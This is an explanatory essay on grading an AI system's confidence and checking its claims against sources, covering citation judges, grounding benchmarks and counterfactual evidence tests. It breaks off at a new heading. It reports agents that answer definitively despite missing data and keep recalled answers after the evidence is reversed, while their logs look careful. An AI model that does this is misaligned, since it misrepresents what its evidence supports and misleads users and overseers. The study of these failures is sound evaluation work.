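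Suppose a researcher checks 20 court reports in one newspaper and finds 19 correct, then checks 1,000 in another and finds 950 correct. The natural estimate of reliability is 95% for both. One more error in each would lower the first estimate to about 90% and leave the second at about 95%.

In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet, likely by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. It had given the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001, but the 2013 range was based on far more research.

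The 0.668 for Maria Keller has very little weight, because checking a date of birth would change it to about 0.93 or about 0.01. An investigator who had checked every available record and still arrived at 0.668 would have much less reason to keep looking.

### Jeffrey's rule

Ordinary Bayesian updating assumes that whoever updates has become certain of the evidence. On learning B, they replace P(C) with P(C | B). But the system never becomes certain that the report is about Maria Keller. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, with the example of a piece of cloth seen by candlelight, which looks green but might be blue. If something changes the probability of B without making it certain, then

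P_new(C) = P_new(B) × P(C | B) + P_new(not B) × P(C | not B)

This rule for updating confidence is adapted from the formula for the ceiling. When the date of birth matches, the probability of B becomes 0.98 and the confidence rises from 0.668 to about 0.93.

The rule holds only if the new information leaves P(C | B) and P(C | not B) unchanged. A bare list of defendants with their dates of birth meets this condition. But if the register also shows that an appeal court acquitted the defendant, the entry raises b to 0.98 and cuts P(C | B) from 0.95 to almost zero. A system that updated only b would become 93% confident of the conviction, even though the register shows that a court quashed it.

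Jeffrey's rule also doesn't determine how far a matching date should move b. Someone has to supply that number, and people often can't or won't. Several institutions have therefore written rules that use words instead of numbers to limit confidence.

### Medicine

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low in certainty. In *Screening for hypertension in adults*, a protocol for updating a Canadian guideline, evidence from trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then look for five problems:

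- risk of bias, meaning flaws in the design or conduct of the studies;
- inconsistency, meaning unexplained differences between their results;
- indirectness, meaning that the studies examined something other than what the question is about;
- imprecision, usually because there were too few participants;
- publication bias, meaning that some studies are missing because nobody published them.

Reviewers can also raise a rating. The Italian *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease* list a large effect and an effect that grows with the dose among the reasons for doing so. To judge indirectness, the Italian panel compared the patients, treatments, comparison treatments and outcomes in the studies with those in its own questions.

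Indirectness is the medical version of a binding failure. *A CE/TA-stratified systematic review and evidence map of matcha and green tea* found seven human studies, with 214 participants, on stress and the stress hormone cortisol. But the evidence came largely from green tea or L-theanine, a compound in tea, rather than matcha itself. The reviewers rated this evidence low because of its indirectness and imprecision.

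However, lowering certainty by one level for indirectness would be much too lenient for the claim about Maria Keller, because an excellent court report about Martin Keller would still leave it with moderate certainty. Green tea resembles matcha, so a study of one is some evidence about the other, but a report on Martin's conviction is no evidence about Maria's. In the formula, P(C | not B) may be well above the base rate for a related drink, but for an unrelated person it is just the base rate.

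GRADE also ties wording to the certainty rating. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives the standard phrases: a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably" reduces it at moderate certainty, and "may" reduce it at low certainty, while its effects are "very uncertain" at very low certainty. An AI system could easily do the same, as long as its choice of phrase was based on something other than fluency.

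### Climate science and intelligence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors use these ratings to choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high, which readers should not interpret as a probability. A separate likelihood scale uses percentages, and authors should normally apply it to an event or outcome only when their confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the evidence and agreement ratings.

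Two rules in the guidance fit the Keller case. The first, which applies Keynes's distinction, is that authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The second is that when one finding depends on another, authors should rate the two separately. An answer that followed the second rule would rate "the report is about Maria Keller" separately from "if so, she has a conviction".

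US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. The directive defines seven bands of likelihood. It treats an analyst's confidence separately, and that confidence may rest on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

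| IPCC term | Probability | ODNI term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

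Maria Keller's conviction, at 0.668, counts as "likely" on both scales. But a reader who knew only the IPCC's definition could think the word covers any probability up to certainty. The IPCC would probably not use the word here, because a single newspaper item is limited evidence.

### How consistently people apply the rules

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed experts who were contributing to IPCC reports in 2018 (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). They asked the experts what range of probabilities best fitted phrases such as "likely" with "high confidence", and counted a range as correct if it fell within the official one.

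Experts' ranges for "likely" were correct 50% of the time when the phrase came with high confidence and 18% of the time when it came with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", they were correct 42% and 20% of the time. The test is somewhat strict, because an expert who put "likely" at 60% to 80% would fail even though the guidance describes the boundaries as fuzzy. That strictness less easily explains the difference between high and medium confidence, because the official ranges are the same for both.

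"Medium confidence" moved the experts' ranges towards 50%. They evidently treated it as a reason to change the probability, as the formula for the ceiling would, but they moved the probability towards the middle of the scale instead of towards a base rate. This is a mistake when the event would be very unlikely even without the evidence.

Of the physical scientists, 81% reported following the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) conclude that confidence statements often come from expert judgement rather than a repeatable process, and recommend basing these statements on systematic reviews.

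The evidence from the intelligence agencies is less quantitative but supports the same conclusion. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written in 2019 and since released, describes how the 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels without defining them. Agencies then disagreed about the criteria: all of them put the quality of sources first, but some also counted the number of assumptions or the difficulty of the question. The confusion continued after the 2015 revision, and most reports appeared to default to "moderate", a grade from which readers learn little if almost everything gets it.

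The agencies do check whether reports meet the standards. According to *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019), two raters assess each report and agree on a rating, and a third checks it. This may well improve the ratings, but an agreed rating can't show whether the two raters would have reached it separately. A useful precaution from the IPCC guidance is to have each author write down a view before the group discusses it.

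Published reviews that use GRADE differ even in what they mean by its levels. In *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, high certainty means that the true effect lies close to the estimate. In *The effectiveness of aerobic exercise on pain and disability*, it means that further research is very unlikely to change the reviewers' confidence, which is close to Keynes's weight. *Pulmonary Telerehabilitation in COPD Patients* counts how many of the five grounds raise no concern, with five for high and four for moderate. Three reviews can't show how common each reading is, but a reader can't tell from the word "moderate" alone which one applies.

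In a background paper on its methods, the IPCC (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems cannot assign such ratings, because the ratings need human judgement and sometimes knowledge that nobody has published yet. That may be a good reason to keep authors in charge of a climate assessment, but a program can still cap the confidence of answers about people. Experiments are needed to test whether language models actually lower their confidence when evidence is weak.

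### Do verbal grades hide a probability?

A landlord deciding whether to let a flat to Maria Keller reads that she has a fraud conviction, with "moderate confidence". The right decision depends on how likely it is that she has one. The objection to verbal grades is that they leave the reader to guess a probability that the assessor could have given. They also can't be checked for calibration, because nobody has defined how often claims made with moderate confidence should turn out true.

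Separate scales for probability and confidence can contradict each other. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, but adds that confidence in this judgement is low. The paper calls the combination nonsensical, and a calculation shows why. Suppose the reasoning behind a 97% estimate has only a 40% chance of being sound, and that without it an invasion would be 20% likely. The probability of invasion is then 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.51, so the analyst should have written "roughly even chance".

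Defenders of grades can reply that a grade is meant to describe the weight of the evidence, not to give a vague probability. A single number leaves that weight out. Two tenants might each have a 0.668 probability of a conviction, one based on a single ambiguous newspaper item and the other on an exhaustive search. The landlord would have good reason to wait for another document in the first case and little reason in the second.

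The reply is right about weight, but it works only if readers keep the two scales apart, and Kause and colleagues found that even the IPCC's own experts often don't. Doubt about identity should also still lower the probability, rather than being moved into the grade, because a conviction is less likely if the report may be about someone else. The grade can then describe how much evidence there is and what might change the estimate. For Maria Keller, the AI would tell the user that the chance of a conviction is about two in three, that this estimate rests on one newspaper report with no first name, and that the date of birth in the court's register would probably settle the matter.

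## Checking claims against their sources

The confidence ceiling for the Keller answer depends partly on how likely the claim is if the newspaper report really is about Maria Keller. Estimating that requires comparing the report with the claim and judging whether the report supports it. Researchers first used human raters for this. They now use language models for most of it because the models are much cheaper, but the models' judgments often differ from those of human raters.

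### What raters decide

Much of this work goes back to attribution to identified sources, a standard Rashkin and colleagues set out in the paper that proposed the "According to P" test. Raters see a question, the system's answer and a source. They first decide whether they can understand the answer on its own. If they can, they decide whether the source supports all the information in it.

Because the second question covers *all* the information, an answer fails if even one detail is unsupported. Raters also have to set aside what they know, so an answer they know is true still fails if the source doesn't support it.

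### From an answer to labelled claims

Once someone has split a longer answer into atomic claims, a rater or checker finds the relevant passage for each claim and labels how the passage relates to it.

Checking methods differ in how finely they split text into claims. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for a commercial checking service, treats each sentence as one claim and requires the sources to support it completely. In its example, "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" fails because the year is wrong. FActScore might split the same sentence into three atomic claims and give it a score of two thirds. Google's service also skips sentences that need no evidence, such as "Here is what I found."

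Finding the passage can be hard. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot of an in-house assistant at Bloomberg, the financial data company, with 55 users and about 4,000 questions. Some of the assistant's links led to addresses that were not among the retrieved documents. Others led to a real document that didn't contain the relevant text, which the paper calls citation drift. Even when the document was right, users could struggle to find the supporting lines. The paper therefore separates groundedness, meaning that the sources support the claim, from traceability, meaning that a reader can get from the claim to the exact supporting passage.

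The most useful labels are *supported*, *contradicted* and *not addressed*, though names and categories vary. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) note in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that the FActScore method used "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant", while AttrScore used "attributable", "extrapolatory" and "contradictory". Merging *contradicted* and *not addressed* into "unsupported" loses information that matters for confidence. If the court register records that Maria Keller was acquitted, the probability that she has a conviction should fall sharply, but if the source doesn't mention her licence, the probability that she lost it should stay at the base rate.

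Two scores measure how well an answer's citations support its claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose, leaving aside the doubt about identity, that a system has found a directory of accountants and a court register that both clearly identify Maria Keller. Its answer contains five claims and six citations:

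| Claim | Citations | Claim supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is an accountant | directory | yes | 1 of 1 |
| She works in Graz | directory | yes | 1 of 1 |
| A court convicted her of fraud | register, directory | yes | 1 of 2 |
| The conviction was in 2021 | register | yes | 1 of 1 |
| She lost her licence | register | no | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 4/5, or 0.8, and citation precision is 4/6, or about 0.67. Deleting the two useless citations would raise precision to 1 without making any claim better supported. Deleting the sentence about the licence as well would raise recall to 1. Neither score measures whether an answer is complete, so an answer that gave only her occupation would also score 1 on both, even though it wouldn't address the user's question.

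### How automated checkers work

One kind of checker is an entailment model, a classifier trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. Given a passage and a claim, it estimates how likely the passage is to imply the claim, contradict it or do neither. Another kind, usually called a judge, is a general language model with written instructions. Given the source and the answer, it returns a label or a score on a scale such as 1 to 5.

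Google's service takes an answer and up to 200 passages. In less than half a second, it returns citations for individual sentences and a support score from 0 to 1, which loosely approximates the share of claims that the passages support. In one example, the passages describe the film *Titanic*, and the answer says that James Cameron directed it and that Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet starred in it. The answer scores 0.54, and the sentence about the stars gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film.

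A second example in Google Cloud's documentation seems to cite the wrong passage. The answer, which scores 0.99, states that Cameron directed the film and that it came out in 1997. But the citation for the release date leads to a passage about the ship and its sinking in 1912, which doesn't mention 1997. The date is in the other passage. This may be an error in the documentation rather than real output, but a developer who looked only at the score would miss it.

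### FACTS Grounding

FActScore and the ALCE benchmark both date from 2023. ALCE scores how completely and correctly answers cite their sources. FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, December 2024) tests whether models can write long answers based only on a document they are given. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers.

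*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) describes a second version with the same prompts, a revised instruction for the judges, and two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it. The answer must also address the request, so a model can't pass by writing that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell.

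This is much stricter than measuring the share of claims that are supported. If an answer makes 20 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being supported, all 20 will be supported only 67% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro led the second version in December 2025 with 74.2%. Newer models didn't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, although it easily beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that needed memory or web search. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5. In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%. Several generations of models have appeared since, so these figures don't describe today's best systems.

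The choice of judges seems to affect scores a great deal. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists a self-reported 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently on the benchmark's first version. The two model versions may differ, but stricter judging probably explains much of the drop to 74.2%.

### How far checkers agree with people

Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. The published precision and recall figures imply that people found 252 of these answers grounded and 68 ungrounded. The counts in the table are also inferred from those figures. "Old" and "new" refer to the instructions from the benchmark's first and second versions.

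| Judge | Instructions | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) | Overall agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | old | 10 | 3 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | old | 20 | 29 | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | old | 19 | 54 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 33 | 42 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | new | 46 | 69 | 72% |
| A program that passes everything | none | 0 | 0 | 79% |

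Overall agreement with people is a poor guide to a judge's quality when most answers are grounded. A program that marked every answer as grounded without reading it would agree with people more often than either of the judges now in use. Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight, by which the two current judges do better than the previous three. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded answers.

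The false alarms also limit the highest score a model can get. The two judges passed 83% and 73% of the answers that people considered grounded. If those rates hold on the leaderboard, a model that gave only grounded answers would score about 78%. GPT-5.2's 76.17% may therefore be close to the highest score possible with these judges, and the remaining 24 points are not a reliable measure of how often its answers are unsupported.

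Cheng and colleagues use two judges because models tend to favour their own output. In the December results, the two judge models came second and third. That could easily be a coincidence, but judges from companies with no model in the ranking would be more reassuring.

### Where checkers go wrong

#### The wording of the instructions

The same tests show how much a judge's instructions matter. Cheng and colleagues describe the new instructions as a slight modification of the old ones. With GPT-5, the change raised the number of ungrounded answers caught from 19 to 46, and the number of grounded answers wrongly failed from 18 to 69. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the number of ungrounded answers caught fell from 23 to 7. A developer can't assume that wording which makes one judge stricter will do the same for another.

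Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took instructions for several kinds of judging, had a language model write four paraphrases of each, and gave all five wordings to five models. They measured agreement between the wordings with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 when identical instructions were repeated, and 0.80 among ten human annotators who worked from the different wordings.

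Judges were steadiest when rating groundedness, with an average of 0.69, compared with 0.47 for correctness and 0.28 for general quality in open-ended answers. Groundedness is probably easier to rate because the judge has a text to compare the answer with. But the models varied widely even on this task, from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5.

Annotators rated the paraphrases 76 out of 100 for equivalence, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in meaning. Those differences can't explain all of it, because people who used the same paraphrases agreed more. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining verdicts from several wordings. A selective version of this gave 86% of the full gain in stability for about twice the compute of a single judgement, instead of five times. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge that passed every claim would be perfectly stable.

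#### Quotations that exist but don't support the claim

Another approach is to check whether the words in a quotation appear in the source. This doesn't require a language model. Kabra and colleagues have a model extract passages from the retrieved documents before it writes an answer. They then compute the share of each passage's five-word sequences that also occur in the cited document:

overlap = (five-word sequences found in both) / (five-word sequences in the passage)

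A passage of 14 words has ten five-word sequences, so if eight of them occur in the document, the overlap is 0.8. The system keeps passages above 0.7 and trims those with less overlap to the matching part. If there is no overlap, it searches the other retrieved documents and either corrects the link or drops the passage.

On about 500 questions from the pilot, this removed every link to a document the system hadn't retrieved. With ordinary prompting, between 18% and 54% of answers had contained such a link, depending on the model and the prompt. For the larger model, the share of answers citing at least one document that experts had selected rose to 93%, from 73% with the better of the two prompts. Kabra and colleagues call this share "groundedness", but it doesn't measure whether the document supports each sentence.

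Matching words can also hide a reversal of meaning. If a newspaper reports that the court "did not find M. Keller guilty of fraud in 2021", the words "guilty of fraud in 2021" appear to support a false claim. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had a very small language model extract hazards, causes and other concepts from 300 accident reports, with a quotation as evidence for each. They scored whether the quotations appeared in the report separately from whether the concepts were right. In the condition with the best concept score, 59% of the quotations appeared word for word, but the concept score, which combines precision and recall, was only 32%. Larger models extract concepts better, but a search for matching words still doesn't show whether a quotation is relevant.

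#### Evidence spread over several passages

Suppose the court register lists a fraud conviction and the defendant's date of birth, but no occupation. The accountants' directory gives the same date of birth for Maria Keller. Together, the two pages are good evidence that this accountant has a conviction, but neither supports that claim alone, so a checker that compares the claim with one passage at a time would reject it.

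A checker that reads all the passages together can connect them, but like a human rater, it may do so just because they share a surname. FActScore has the same weakness, and researchers have since proposed a correction that accounts for which person each fact belongs to.

### What happens when a system enforces support

Hard grounding, which does not allow unsupported claims in an answer, is rare. Poudel and colleagues classify 13 systems that combine reasoning with repeated searches, all of which use best-effort or soft grounding. They cite GopherCite as an example of something close to hard grounding. It searches on a fixed schedule, supports its answers with quotations and declines to answer when the support is insufficient. They found no controlled comparison that isolates the effect of stricter grounding.

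If a product had used GPT-5 as a judge to filter the 320 rated answers, 205 would have passed, and 183 of those were grounded. The share of grounded answers would have risen from 79% to 89%. But the product would have withheld 69 grounded answers, more than a quarter of all the grounded ones, and still shown 22 ungrounded ones. A user asking about a criminal record may well accept losing some grounded answers to see fewer ungrounded ones, but a user who wants a summary of a quarterly report may not.

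### Several kinds of support

Sarkar and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no label leaves out much of what a reader needs. They gave four commercial systems a report containing the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" and asked for the company's revenue. All four answers count as supported, but they differ in how they use the source. One system repeated the figure, another quoted it with the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth restated it as "revenue", which assumes that the user meant total revenue.

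The problem is greater for a question such as "Is Acme doing well?", which no sentence in the report answers. The system has to choose what counts as doing well, decide which figures matter, and reduce them to a judgement.

Sarkar and colleagues therefore propose labelling the *relation* between a statement and its source. Their candidates include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on an added assumption. Applied to the Keller case, the labels might look like this:

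| Relation | Source | Statement in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | "M. Keller, 44, was convicted of fraud" | According to the newspaper, "M. Keller, 44, was convicted of fraud" |
| Paraphrase | The same sentence | A court found a 44-year-old called M. Keller guilty of fraud |
| Deduction | The same sentence | At least one person called M. Keller has been convicted of a crime |
| Support with an added assumption | The same sentence | Maria Keller has been convicted of fraud |
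| Induction | Reports of fraud convictions at three branches of a firm | The firm has a wider problem with fraud |

A reader can accept the first three after a glance at the source. The fourth needs a separate check, and the reader would know from the label to check whether Maria Keller is the defendant.

The taxonomy is only a proposal, and nobody has yet tested it with readers. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that almost any inference needs some unstated premise, so the category of added assumptions could take in cases meant for the others. Even inferring "an animal sat on the mat" from "the cat sat on the mat" needs the premise that a cat is an animal. They also leave open whether to attach a label to one passage or to a set of passages, which may conflict. If judges already have trouble with two labels, using five will probably lower their agreement with people further.

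A benchmark may still need a yes or no to compute a total. But for someone reading an answer about a real person, the distinction between a paraphrase and an added assumption seems worth making. An assumption can be given its own probability, as in the formula for the confidence ceiling, while labeling the claim "supported" hides the assumption.

### Agents and their logs

An AI agent that investigates a question may run dozens of searches and calculations before it answers. The evidence for its answer is the log of the records it read and the actions it took. Some claims can only be checked against this log. If an agent reports that the court register contains no entry for Maria Keller, a reader needs the log to see whether the agent searched under the right name and for the right years.

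*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind built from anonymised hospital records. It has 25 types of question with 30 patients each, or 750 cases. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer isn't in any single record, so the agent has to establish a baseline for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, then look for a sufficient rise in later tests, and rule out patients on long-term dialysis. It answers yes, no, undecided for lack of data, or undecided because the evidence is medically ambiguous.

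Each of the 16 systems tested combined a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. The systems gave the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Clinicians had also listed forbidden shortcuts for each type of question, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone, or treating the time a procedure was ordered as the time it took place. When Chatrath and colleagues counted only right verdicts reached without a forbidden shortcut, every system's score fell, by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, so about one in five of its correct verdicts relied on a shortcut.

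One case shows that a system's verdict may not reflect the evidence it found. A patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had sampled. An infection could be neither confirmed nor ruled out, so the right verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen systems answered yes or no anyway, and seven of them answered that there was no infection. GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out the missing test but still answered no. The three systems that gave the right verdict met none of the clinicians' requirements for a sound investigation.

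More broadly, when the reference verdict was one of the two undecided options, the systems gave a definite answer between 21% and 55% of the time.

Chatrath and colleagues also split each report into atomic claims and had GPT-5.5 check each claim against the cited records and label it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. They call the share of supported claims "citation precision", although under the definitions above it is closer to citation recall. A separate score measures how many of the required findings the report covered.

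| Harness | Models | Right verdicts | Claims supported by cited records | Required findings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | five from OpenAI | 66–76% | 96–97% | 67–77% |
| opencode | six open-weight models | 65–74% | 91–94% | 73–79% |
| Gemini CLI | three from Google | 72–73% | 89–90% | 60–79% |
| Claude Code | two from Anthropic | 74–76% | 87–88% | 74–84% |

The share of supported claims hardly varies between models using the same harness, even between a company's small and large models, and it doesn't rise with accuracy. In a separate test, changing the harness but keeping the same model made no clear difference to accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends largely on the model, while the harness largely determines whether a reader can trace a verdict to the records.

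The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Three of the four harnesses ran only their own company's models, so the differences between them could also come from how each company trains its models to write reports. The opencode results reduce this concern a little, because six models from different developers scored within about three points of each other. The choice of judge also complicates the comparison, because GPT-5.5 labelled the claims and the systems with the most supported claims were all from OpenAI.

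GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy, was also one of three models whose majority vote set the reference verdicts. Clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with the reference in 64 of 70 cases, including all 46 in which the three models had been unanimous. But the clinicians worked from the models' reports and didn't search the records themselves, so they could have missed evidence that all three models had overlooked.

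Outright invention was rare in these reports. Each system had retrieved at least 98% of the record identifiers it cited. Among unsupported claims, three to five were unverifiable for every one that the records contradicted. A reviewer should therefore expect few fake records or direct misreadings, and look mainly for claims that go beyond the cited records.

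## Experiments that change the evidence

A log shows which records an agent opened, and a checker can judge whether those records support the answer, but neither shows that the answer depended on them. Zhang and Li prove that inspecting a single run cannot establish whether the answer depended on the records. The example of Maria Keller makes their proof easy to follow.

Suppose two systems are asked whether a woman has been convicted of fraud. Both open the court register, find a conviction, and answer yes, and their logs match word for word. If the register had recorded an acquittal, the first system would have reported it, but the second would still have reported a conviction, perhaps because its training text contained a rumour about her. Only the first system's answer depends on the register, but no score based on the logs can distinguish the two systems.

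A log can be some evidence that a system's answer depended on the register, but it can't make this certain. If nearly every system that produces a similar log would change its answer to match an altered register, then this system's answer probably depended on the register too. Finding out whether they would requires running those systems on altered registers.

### Preserved, withdrawn and reversed evidence

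Zhang and Li tested AI agents that analyse single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell. They edited the data files for each question in three ways. Shuffling the cells and renaming the donors *preserved* the evidence, so the answer should stay the same. Deleting the gene or the group of cells in question *withdrew* the evidence, so the agent should change its answer or report that the data are insufficient. Other edits, such as exchanging the measurements of two genes, *reversed* the evidence, so the data supported a different option. In the court register, the equivalent edits would be reordering the entries, blanking out the verdict, and changing "convicted" to "acquitted".

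An edited copy is a verified counterfactual only if someone has checked which answer it supports. For each question, Zhang and Li chose in advance a calculation that would decide the answer, such as finding which cell type has the highest average activity of a gene, and repeated it on every edited file. They dropped four of their 22 candidate questions because even the unedited data didn't support the official answer. During development, one agent detected a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file. To prevent such leaks, Zhang and Li rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program.

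Let E be the original data, W the data with the evidence withdrawn and R the reversed data. The official answer is k, the answer that R supports is k′, and a(·) is the agent's answer. Evidence-grounded accuracy is then

EGA = P( a(E) = k, and [a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent warns that W can't decide], and a(R) = k′ )

A correct answer on the original data counts only if the model also responds properly in the matching runs on the other two versions. Prior knowledge doesn't lower the score as long as the answer still changes with the data. Zhang and Li sort the correct answers by the same two responses. The last column applies this sorting to one question about the gene PECAM1.

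| Pattern | When the evidence is withdrawn | When the evidence is reversed | PECAM1 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | changes the answer or gives a warning | follows the new evidence | 3 |
| Eliminated | keeps the answer without a warning | follows the new evidence | 2 |
| Recalled | keeps the answer without a warning | keeps the answer | 11 |
| Reacts to withdrawal only | changes the answer or gives a warning | keeps the answer | 0 |

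A fifth group covers runs in which the agent switches to some other option after a reversal or gives no answer. An "eliminated" answer stays the same when evidence is withdrawn because the agent can still rule out the other options. The labels describe patterns in the answers across runs, so an agent whose answer fits the recall pattern may have reached it some other way.

### The PECAM1 question

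The task was to pick which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. All 16 runs on the original data produced the official answer, PECAM1.

Zhang and Li then deleted PECAM1 from the files. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". This answer earned full marks under the benchmark's rules. In the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, in every cell, so that PAX7 had the endothelial pattern. Five runs switched to PAX7 and eleven kept PECAM1.

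Accuracy on this question was 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 3 out of 16, because only the three runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 both warned about the missing gene and followed the reversal. On the original data, the log from Opus 5.5 looked like a careful analysis.

### How much of the accuracy came from the data

The full test had 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark for AI scientists. Agents in the "without data" condition saw only the question and a short background.

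| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the three Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. About a fifth of the correct answers fit the elimination pattern, and a similar share fit the recall pattern.

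Random variation doesn't explain this, because answers on the preserved data matched the original answers 98% of the time, as often as two runs on the same files did. After withdrawal, the Claude agents warned in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still chose the official answer. This was partly because the format gave them no way to decline. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, credit for the official answer on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%, with no loss of accuracy on the original files. The option helped much less after a reversal, where the data do support an answer. In that condition, 61% of runs followed the data and 30% kept the official answer.

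Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, though 18 questions are too few to rank the agents. When Zhang and Li resampled the questions, they got a plausible range of 39% to 80% for how often Opus 5.5 follows reversed evidence. The sample was small because they built and checked every edit by hand.

Ordinary scoring misses the problem and penalises agents that avoid it, because an agent that follows reversed data gives an answer that no longer matches the key. When Zhang and Li compared runs that followed a reversal with runs that didn't, the run that followed it got the higher benchmark score only 11% of the time (counting ties as half). A language model that judged the whole analysis against the official answer scored that run higher only 12% of the time. Telling the judge that matching the official answer wasn't enough raised the figure to 83%.

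### Prior knowledge or weak analysis?

An agent might keep its answer because it can't analyse the data well, or because what it learned in training overrides the analysis. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions with a meaningless code, in both the files and the text. The measurements stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use what they knew about the genes.

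| Claude agents, ten questions | Real gene names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the official answer after a reversal | 36% | 4% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents could clearly do the analysis, but with real names they often failed to act on it. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that prior knowledge was responsible, because replacing the names with codes also removes other clues in the wording.

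These figures also show how much a reader can learn about the data from an agent's answer. Suppose the reader initially thinks the data are equally likely to support the official answer or the alternative, and the agent gives the official answer. If we treat the credit scores as shares of runs, the probability that the data support that answer is 94/(94 + 36), or about 72%, with real names and 91/(91 + 4), or about 96%, with coded names. The agents were slightly less accurate with coded names, but their answers were much better evidence of what the files contained.

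Zhang and Li also tried four synthetic genetics problems, where agents had little to recall. In one, they swapped the case and control samples, and Opus 5.5's estimate of the difference went from 1.87 to −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so the grader failed both answers, even though the estimate had reversed exactly as the data had. Across these problems, the agents' main weakness was imprecise analysis.

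### When an agent has reason to distrust the data

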